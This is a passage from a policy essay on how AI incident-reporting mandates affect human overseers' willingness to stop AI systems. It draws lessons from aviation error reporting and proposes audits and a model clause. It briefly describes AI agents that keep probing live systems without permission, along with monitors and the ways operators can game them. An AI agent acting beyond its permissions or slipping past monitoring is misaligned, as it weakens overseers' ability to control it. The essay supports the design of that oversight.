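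DFW TRACON reported two operational errors in the first half of 2004. After federal investigators arrived and the facility began checking recordings, it reported 36 in the next six months, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005). Anne Whiteman, the whistleblower, largely blamed a programme that gave controllers time off if the facility had no errors for a quarter. The programme may have made matters worse, but it began in 2002, about six years after supervisors stopped checking recordings.

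Managers then replayed the recordings but misclassified what they saw. A second investigation, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), found 62 such events between November 2005 and July 2007. Managers had recorded 39 as pilots' mistakes and dismissed the other 23 as non-events. In some cases they relied on a radar sensor that showed the aircraft farther apart than the controller's screen had.

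In four and a half months of 2007, Dallas managers blamed pilots for 32 events, eight of which were controllers' errors. At other facilities of the same kind, 14 of the 533 events blamed on pilots were controllers' errors. The inspector general found compelling evidence that the Dallas managers had acted deliberately but could not establish a motive. The managers did have an interest in keeping the count of controllers' errors low, and the person who checked their classifications reported to them.

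Dallas was unusual, as *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2009) examined 372 events elsewhere and found only three that managers should have recorded as controllers' errors. But the Dallas case shows how relabelling, which also occurs in police records, can survive a reform. The first investigation forced managers to examine suspected errors but still let them decide how to classify them. Immunity for controllers would not have removed the managers' own interest in the figures. The second investigation recommended unannounced outside audits, automatic detection and quality checkers who did not answer to the facility's managers.

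### The decision to abandon a landing

In a *go-around*, a pilot abandons a landing, climbs away and usually tries again. It is aviation's closest parallel to a precautionary intervention. It uses extra fuel and time, and nobody can prove afterwards that the landing would have gone wrong. Airlines generally require a go-around if an approach is *unstable* below a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply.

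Many airlines have a no-fault policy, under which they promise not to punish pilots for going around. Often either pilot can call for a go-around and the other must comply. The no-fault policy is meant to reduce the reporting penalty *r* in the threshold formula to zero. A pilot may still have to record the event, but the record shouldn't count against them.

Even so, few crews go around when the rules say they should. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit research organisation, reported in 2017 that up to about 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3% of those. At those rates, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones and 1,200 go-arounds. Nearly all of the other 38,800 would land safely, so pilots learn that continuing is fine.

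The foundation's surveys pointed to several causes. Pilots who continued tended to see less risk and to discuss the approach less with their colleague. Many considered the criteria for a stable approach unrealistic, and managers did little when crews ignored them. A promise not to punish go-arounds addresses none of these. The 3% figure shows that removing blame is not enough to make people step in, though no-fault policies may still help, since pilots might go around even less without them.

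Aiming for as many go-arounds as possible would also be a mistake. The foundation found that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome, and the FAA lists unexpected go-arounds among the events that can bring aircraft dangerously close together.

Flight recorders store the speed and descent of every approach, so airlines know how often crews continue an unstable one. They can therefore count probable missed interventions as well as go-arounds.

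### Where protection stops

In the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, the psychologist James Reason criticises the "no-blame" approach because it fails to deal with people who knowingly take dangerous risks. He prefers a *just culture*, in which everyone knows in advance where the line is between honest error and unacceptable conduct. Aviation organisations that have tried to draw this line judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable.

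The European Union made non-punitive reporting a legal requirement in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It requires aviation staff to report specified events within 72 hours and bars employers from penalising them on the basis of those reports. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take the care plainly required. Ordinary carelessness is usually protected. The regulation also bars governments from taking action over inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report, but it leaves national criminal law in place, so a pilot who reports can't be certain of avoiding prosecution.

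Legal protection doesn't persuade everyone to report. In a survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, 33% admitted withholding or playing down safety information in their airline's reporting system. In an earlier survey of pilots based in Australia, 53% did. European law gives just culture firmer backing, but the two groups differ in other ways, and the researchers could not say whether the law explained the gap.

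Confidentiality keeps some safety information from the public. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the regulation's confidentiality covered information a Dutch broadcaster had requested about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine. Passengers generally can't use confidential reports to learn which airline's crews make the most mistakes, so critics can fairly say that a rule meant to protect pilots also protects companies.

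Existing practices partly address these problems. NASA publishes anonymised accounts, and Denmark publishes annual summaries. The American scheme does not replace any report that another rule requires, so an airline can't use it to hide a crash. Sharing reports across the industry also counters the kind of company secrecy that preceded the TWA crash. But confidential reports are a weak defence against dishonest managers. In Dallas, the truth came out because of a whistleblower, original recordings and investigators with the power to demand them.

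### What AI oversight lacks

Pilots at rival airlines fly similar aircraft under common rules, and the analysts who read their reports include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. AI overseers have no shared profession. A nurse who overrides a sepsis alert and a programmer who halts a coding agent have different training and describe problems in different terms, so a single office would struggle to judge both reports.

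The American scheme also works because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence and can promise not to. Most people who oversee AI have no licence for that work and have more to fear from a manager than from a regulator. NASA's returned strip would not stop an employer from sacking them. The scheme for air traffic controllers is a better model, because the FAA employs them and gave up its own right to discipline them.

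A confidential channel in an AI law would also need an operator that both overseers and companies trust. NASA has technical knowledge and no power to punish, and according to the FAA, it has gone decades without a breach of confidentiality. METR also has technical knowledge and no power to punish, but its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

Commercial secrets may be the hardest obstacle. A pilot's report of misreading a runway sign reveals little that a rival airline could use, but the log of a failed AI agent may expose customers' data or the abilities of an unreleased model. Deleting names may also fail to hide the source. NASA can disguise one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a rival could guess which one had an unusual failure from a detailed account of it.

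## Writing rules that do not count against caution

Aviation's protections apply after a pilot has made a mistake, but an AI overseer has to decide whether to step in before anyone knows if something is wrong. A reporting mandate can discourage the overseer from stepping in even if it shields honest reporters from punishment. The mandate's wording affects how much an overseer loses by intervening (*r* in the threshold formula). No published experiment appears to have compared different wordings, so the case for each drafting choice rests on theory and on experience in other fields.

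### What triggers a report

The most direct remedy is to require a report when the system fails or someone is harmed, whether or not a person intervened. California adopted roughly this rule in 2026, so a human takeover based on an unfounded hunch no longer adds to a company's reported total.

A rule that requires a report only after harm occurs leaves the operator little room to argue about whether to report, because there is usually a victim or a ruined database. But such a rule, like Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, doesn't cover disasters that overseers prevent.

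A reporting rule triggered by failure covers more events, but the operator's own engineers decide whether the system failed. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would settle part of that decision in advance. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a case for why it poses no unacceptable threat to national security, and any event that undermined the case would count as an incident. The developer couldn't easily redefine failure afterwards, though it would have a reason to promise as little as possible in its case.

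The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) scheme includes a reporting rule that favours stopping agents quickly. Members would have to report an agent that keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it lacks permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). An overseer who halts the agent at the first suspicion avoids having to report it under this rule. But the duty depends on when somebody became suspicious, so managers may prefer that nobody write suspicions down.

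### Human and automatic stops

Many AI agents run alongside software that blocks dangerous commands. If a mandate counts only the stops made by humans, an operator can improve its figures by leaving more stops to the software, even where the software is worse than humans at making them. Counting human and software stops together removes that advantage.

A count that combines human and software stops still penalises an overseer who stops the agent when the software might not have. American nuclear regulators had the same problem with manual scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns started by an operator), and renaming the event did not solve it. The operator of an AI system can also reduce both kinds of stop by making the blocking software less sensitive.

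The combined count doesn't seem to have deterred operators much from ordering scrams, which already cost millions of dollars. Stopping a coding agent may delay work by only five minutes, and the same penalty could easily outweigh that delay. The safer wording requires operators to record both kinds of stop on separate lines and attaches no consequence to the total.

### A separate line for caution

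A mandate could also leave precautionary interventions out of the count. This works only if overseers can be sure, when deciding whether to act, that the intervention will be excluded. New York's exclusion for heart patients in shock depended partly on reviewers who ruled on each case later, which may be why it reassured doctors less than the state had hoped.

Critics object that every exclusion gives the operator discretion, and they have good evidence. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim describe state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report data breaches. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Wei and Heim also describe how carmakers exploited vague federal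 rules on safety defects by denying that defects existed or were related to safety. One carmaker later recalled its cars over the problem it had disputed.

Even if a mandate required companies to report every intervention, someone would still have to decide what counts as one, and California's companies disagreed about that for a decade. A mandate could avoid this disagreement by counting every switch to manual control that a sensor detects, but that rule would penalise caution the most.

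Reporting precautionary interventions on a separate line is better than excluding them. If an operator must list them and keep the supporting records, it can move an awkward event from one line to another but can't leave it out of the report. An outsider can then check a sample of the interventions on that line, though the critics are right if no one does such checks.

### Rates that cannot rank

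Publishing a rate is fairer than publishing a count, because a busy system gives its overseers more occasions to step in. But an operator can inflate the denominator. If the rate is interventions per command, an agent that opens 10,000 harmless files will lower it. Counting only miles on a particular type of road, or commands of a particular type, makes the denominator harder to inflate.

Even a good rate may not be enough to rank systems. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for compliance can't show which system is better without further assumptions. Their main example is self-driving cars, since companies drive on different roads and log different things, and a takeover may not measure safety at all.

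Road type alone can have a large effect. Suppose two companies run identical cars, whose drivers take over once every 500 miles in cities and once every 10,000 miles on motorways. A company that does 80% of its driving in cities will average about 620 miles per takeover. One that does 20% in cities will average about 2,080, and will look more than three times as good.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states the claim first and then the evidence it would need. Anyone comparing two systems would have to define the ability, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use and the standard of comparison, and say who controls the data. Lin and colleagues regard a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars as stronger than a raw count because it compared crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. The study's conclusions still depend on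 how well that benchmark matches the roads Waymo used.

This is a position paper with no new data, and nobody has tried out the contract. But the argument is sound and applies equally to hospital software and coding agents. Lin and colleagues treat a bad ranking as a mistaken inference. They leave out another reason to avoid rankings that matters here, which is that a ranking can change the behaviour of the people it measures.

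### Who reads the details

If only the regulator sees individual reports, a single takeover can't become a news story. Confidentiality is among the best-supported drafting choices, with evidence from Danish aviation and heart surgery in Ontario.

Secrecy also protects bad operators. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, proposes a default of "reports confidential, lessons public". A company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it could not decide alone what was published. The lessons can still reveal which company was involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, warns that very narrow categories can identify the source of a rare incident, while broad ones hide important differences.

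Published totals can also discourage caution if they are mainly counts of interventions. A regulator would do better to publish figures on harm, serious failures and the amount of use, along with an estimate of how often overseers stepped in when they should have.

Confidentiality doesn't guarantee that companies will take part. America's railway regulator set up a confidential scheme modelled on NASA's, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim.

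### Targets and concealment

A ban on intervention targets and rankings for individual overseers would block the most direct way that published figures influence the person at the controls. Incentive theory and the example of Uber's target of 13 miles per intervention both support a ban, but no study shows how much difference it would make. A manager can also get around it by repeatedly asking the same driver whether their last takeover was necessary. The ban has to allow retraining for an overseer who keeps missing hazards, and a simulator test is a fairer basis for that than a count of the overseer's interventions.

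The operator also needs a reason to keep honest records. If disclosing an event costs the operator 10, and hiding it carries a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty needed to deter hiding is 50. An audit that raised that chance to one in two would cut the penalty needed to 20, so inspection can partly replace large fines.

Heavy penalties for failing to report can lead firms to file large numbers of trivial reports, as seems to have happened with American banks. They can also lead firms to keep fewer records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies do this deliberately when they expect the records to appear in court. A rule against concealment therefore also has to cover an operator's failure to keep records.

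Rule writers must also choose whether to protect disclosures. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a policy that reduces or waives the penalty if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The policy excludes serious cases and bad faith. But punishment can also be useful. Wei and Heim cite a finding that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1%, possibly because it deterred careless practices.

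### Auditing the decisions nobody stopped

These choices all reduce the penalty for stepping in, but they don't show whether overseers step in often enough, because a missed intervention usually leaves no report. To estimate how many interventions were missed, someone has to examine decisions that the overseers left alone.

In this invented example, a monitoring program flags 10,000 of an AI system's decisions in a year for overseers to consider. They stop 300, and reviewers later judge that 240 of those stops were warranted, given what the overseers knew at the time. The reviewers also check a random sample of 400 of the other 9,700 decisions and find 12 that an overseer should have stopped. That is 3% of the sample, which suggests about 291 missed stops among the 9,700. The overseers therefore made 240 of an estimated 531 warranted stops, or about 45%.

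| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stops | 300 | 200 |
| Warranted stops | 240 | 160 |
| Missed interventions in a sample of 400 | 12 | 20 |
| Estimated missed interventions (95% interval) | 291 (130 to 450) | 490 (280 to 700) |
| Share of warranted stops made (95% interval) | 45% (35% to 65%) | 25% (19% to 36%) |

In the second year, the published count improves by a third, but overseers make only 25% of the warranted stops, down from 45%. Checking only the stops they made would not reveal this decline, because 80% of those stops were warranted in each year.

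The samples are small, so the comparison needs care. If the true rate of missed interventions had stayed the same, a difference as large as the one between 12 and 20 would still occur about 15% of the time. The fall in the share is harder to attribute to chance, because the overseers made 80 fewer warranted stops. Even with no increase in missed interventions, the share would have dropped to 35%. The audit doesn't show why. Overseers may have held back because of the report, or the system may have become too dangerous for them to keep up with.

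#### Errors by the reviewers

Because missed interventions are rare, small reviewer errors can badly distort the estimate. Suppose overseers should have stopped only 1% of the 9,700 decisions they let through, and reviewers wrongly counted 2% of the harmless ones as misses. In a sample of 400, reviewers would find four real misses and about eight false ones, again 12 in total. Overseers would have made 71% of the warranted stops, but the audit would put the figure at 45%. To measure this error, the organisers can plant decisions in the sample that a panel of experts has already agreed were fine. They can also include some of last year's cases to see whether the reviewers have become stricter.

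Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known, distorts the results in both directions. A reviewer who knows that a patient died will find too many warning signs in the record. Most missed interventions do no harm, however, and a reviewer who knows that nothing happened is likely to overlook them. Reviewers should therefore see each record only up to the moment of decision, with the outcome and the overseer's choice removed. They should also see it at its original speed, because a driver who had two seconds to react looks negligent to someone who can replay the video for ten minutes.

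#### Who does the reviewing

Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, because the operator has the logs and technical knowledge but also an interest in the result. Excluding the operator would make many audits impossible, but the regulator can choose the reviewers and draw the sample after the year has ended, when the operator can no longer prepare the chosen cases. An audit would prove little if the operator chose the dates, as OpenAI did for METR's investigators.

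The operator may also control what the monitoring program flags. If the operator raises the threshold for flagging, borderline decisions drop out of the 10,000, and the audit no longer covers any missed interventions among them. The reviewers therefore need a second sample, drawn from unflagged decisions. Automated monitors miss many problems even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

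#### Privacy and cost

The records may contain patients' histories, customers' files or video of the overseer. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research that recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. They also note that cutting data to protect privacy can leave too little to trace what happened. A reasonable compromise is to let the reviewers see full records on a secure system but take only their verdicts out of it.

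Those verdicts should not include overseers' names, because ranking individuals on so few decisions would reward luck. If 20 overseers shared the 9,700 decisions equally, the sample would contain about 20 decisions by each, with fewer than one expected miss per overseer.

If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every case, 400 cases take 200 hours. A large hospital or an AI developer could manage that, but it would be a heavy load for a small firm, which a regulator could audit every few years instead. Sampling more heavily from the riskiest decisions also makes the estimate more precise. If 240 of the 291 missed interventions fell in a group of 1,700 decisions with high risk scores, taking half the sample from that group would narrow the interval by roughly a quarter without adding any reviews.

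An audit of this size can't measure very rare mistakes. If overseers miss one case in 10,000, a sample of 400 will nearly always contain none. Even if the sample contains none, the 9,700 could still include about 70 missed interventions. Planting hazards in a simulator is a better way to test whether overseers react to rare dangers.

### What current proposals say about overseers

Current proposals for AI incident reporting pay far more attention to getting events reported than to whether overseers step in.

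In *AI Incidents*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose compulsory reports of near misses as well as harm. They define a near miss as harm that was avoided by chance or because someone or something intercepted it. Their proposal would therefore require a report both when the hospital employee stopped an agent from deleting patient records and when an employee did nothing but the agent happened to crash. In theory, this removes the advantage of waiting, but in practice people are much more likely to notice the halt. They also recommend standard reporting formats and an independent investigation agency. Neither addresses overseers' incentives, though an agency that could obtain logs would be well placed to run an audit.

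Wei and Heim find that reporting systems seldom work both for learning from incidents and for holding companies to account, since fear of fines discourages the candour that learning requires. They report a consensus that people who disclose their own near misses should not be punished, and cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They focus on whether people report events, and don't discuss whether an overseer might step in less often because of the reporting.

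The proposals from 2026 have the same gap, with some partial exceptions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credits for firms that disclose near misses. A credit could reward firms for reports that would otherwise count against them, so managers would welcome interventions, perhaps including needless ones. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that the EU copy its own aviation law, which combines a duty to report with protection for honest mistakes. Both ideas would help overseers only if the benefit reached them as well as the company.

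Sidhu and colleagues compare existing frameworks and offer their own reporting template. It lets people mark information as known, estimated or unknown, which suits an intervention made on suspicion. But it has no field for whether an overseer intervened, and neither the template nor its principles address overseers' incentives. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of only the most serious events and leave reporting of near misses voluntary. That would put little pressure on overseers, but the regulator would learn about averted harm only from companies that chose to report it.

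SAFE has the most industry support. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the alliance behind it had more than 120 members by early August 2026, though not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Members would keep the agent's logs and send a confidential report within four business days, including for certain near misses. Axios reports that an Nvidia executive compared these logs to a flight recorder and said SAFE was modelled on NASA's scheme. But SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA can escape a fine. Members would also report agents that carry on after suspicion arises, which would reward overseers for halting them promptly, whether or not the drafters intended this.

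Public databases usually leave out successful interventions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an incident must pass before it enters a database. The first is that harm occurs and somebody can detect it, and a successful intervention usually prevents the harm.

### A model clause

A clause that combined the better choices might read:

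1. The operator must report to the regulator each event in which the system caused serious harm, or behaved in a way that could have caused it, whether or not anyone intervened.
2. The operator must log the system's decisions and all human and automatic stops, and must list precautionary interventions separately. Nobody may treat the number of precautionary interventions as evidence against the operator or an overseer.
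3. Each year, reviewers appointed by the regulator must examine random samples of the log, including decisions that nobody stopped. They must judge each decision on what the overseer could have known at the time.
4. The regulator must publish the harm, the amount and type of use, and the estimated share of warranted interventions that overseers made. It must correct the operator's totals for errors that the reviewers find, and keep individual records confidential.
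5. The operator must not set targets for an overseer's interventions, rank overseers by them, or penalise a precautionary intervention made in good faith.
6. Knowingly hiding, altering or failing to keep a record carries a higher penalty than the event it concerns.

Suppose a company wants to improve its coding agent's reported figures without making the agent safer. It could list awkward stops as precautionary. If it lists 500, and reviewers find that it should have reported 20 in a sample of 100 to the regulator as dangerous behaviour, paragraph 4 adds about 100 events to the company's total. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone lied, which is useful because inspectors of English police records found many errors but little proof of dishonesty.

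The company could argue instead that the agent's behaviour "could not have" caused serious harm. Paragraph 1 avoids the word "malfunction", so the company can't escape the clause by calling the behaviour an ordinary limitation of the software. But this is the clause's weakest wording, because people will disagree about what might have happened. Published examples would reduce that disagreement but not end it.

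The company could also merge events. If one fault makes the agent delete files for 50 clients, the company will prefer to report one event. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Requiring the company to state the number of clients affected would make merging events less useful.

A company would hide more by recording less in its logs, since reviewers can't sample what it never recorded. Paragraph 6 makes that an offence, but before the agent goes into service, the regulator would need to specify what a log must contain.

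Quiet pressure is the hardest evasion to stop, because a supervisor can discourage halts by sighing at each one, without setting a target or ranking anyone. The clause can't prevent this, but if overseers respond by intervening less, the estimated share of warranted interventions that they actually make should fall, and legally protected employees may explain why.

Nearly all of this depends on paying for the audit. Without an audit, the company could list every stop as precautionary and nobody would check. A government that can't afford reviewers would do better to publish no intervention figures and instead require reports of harm and make operators keep their logs.
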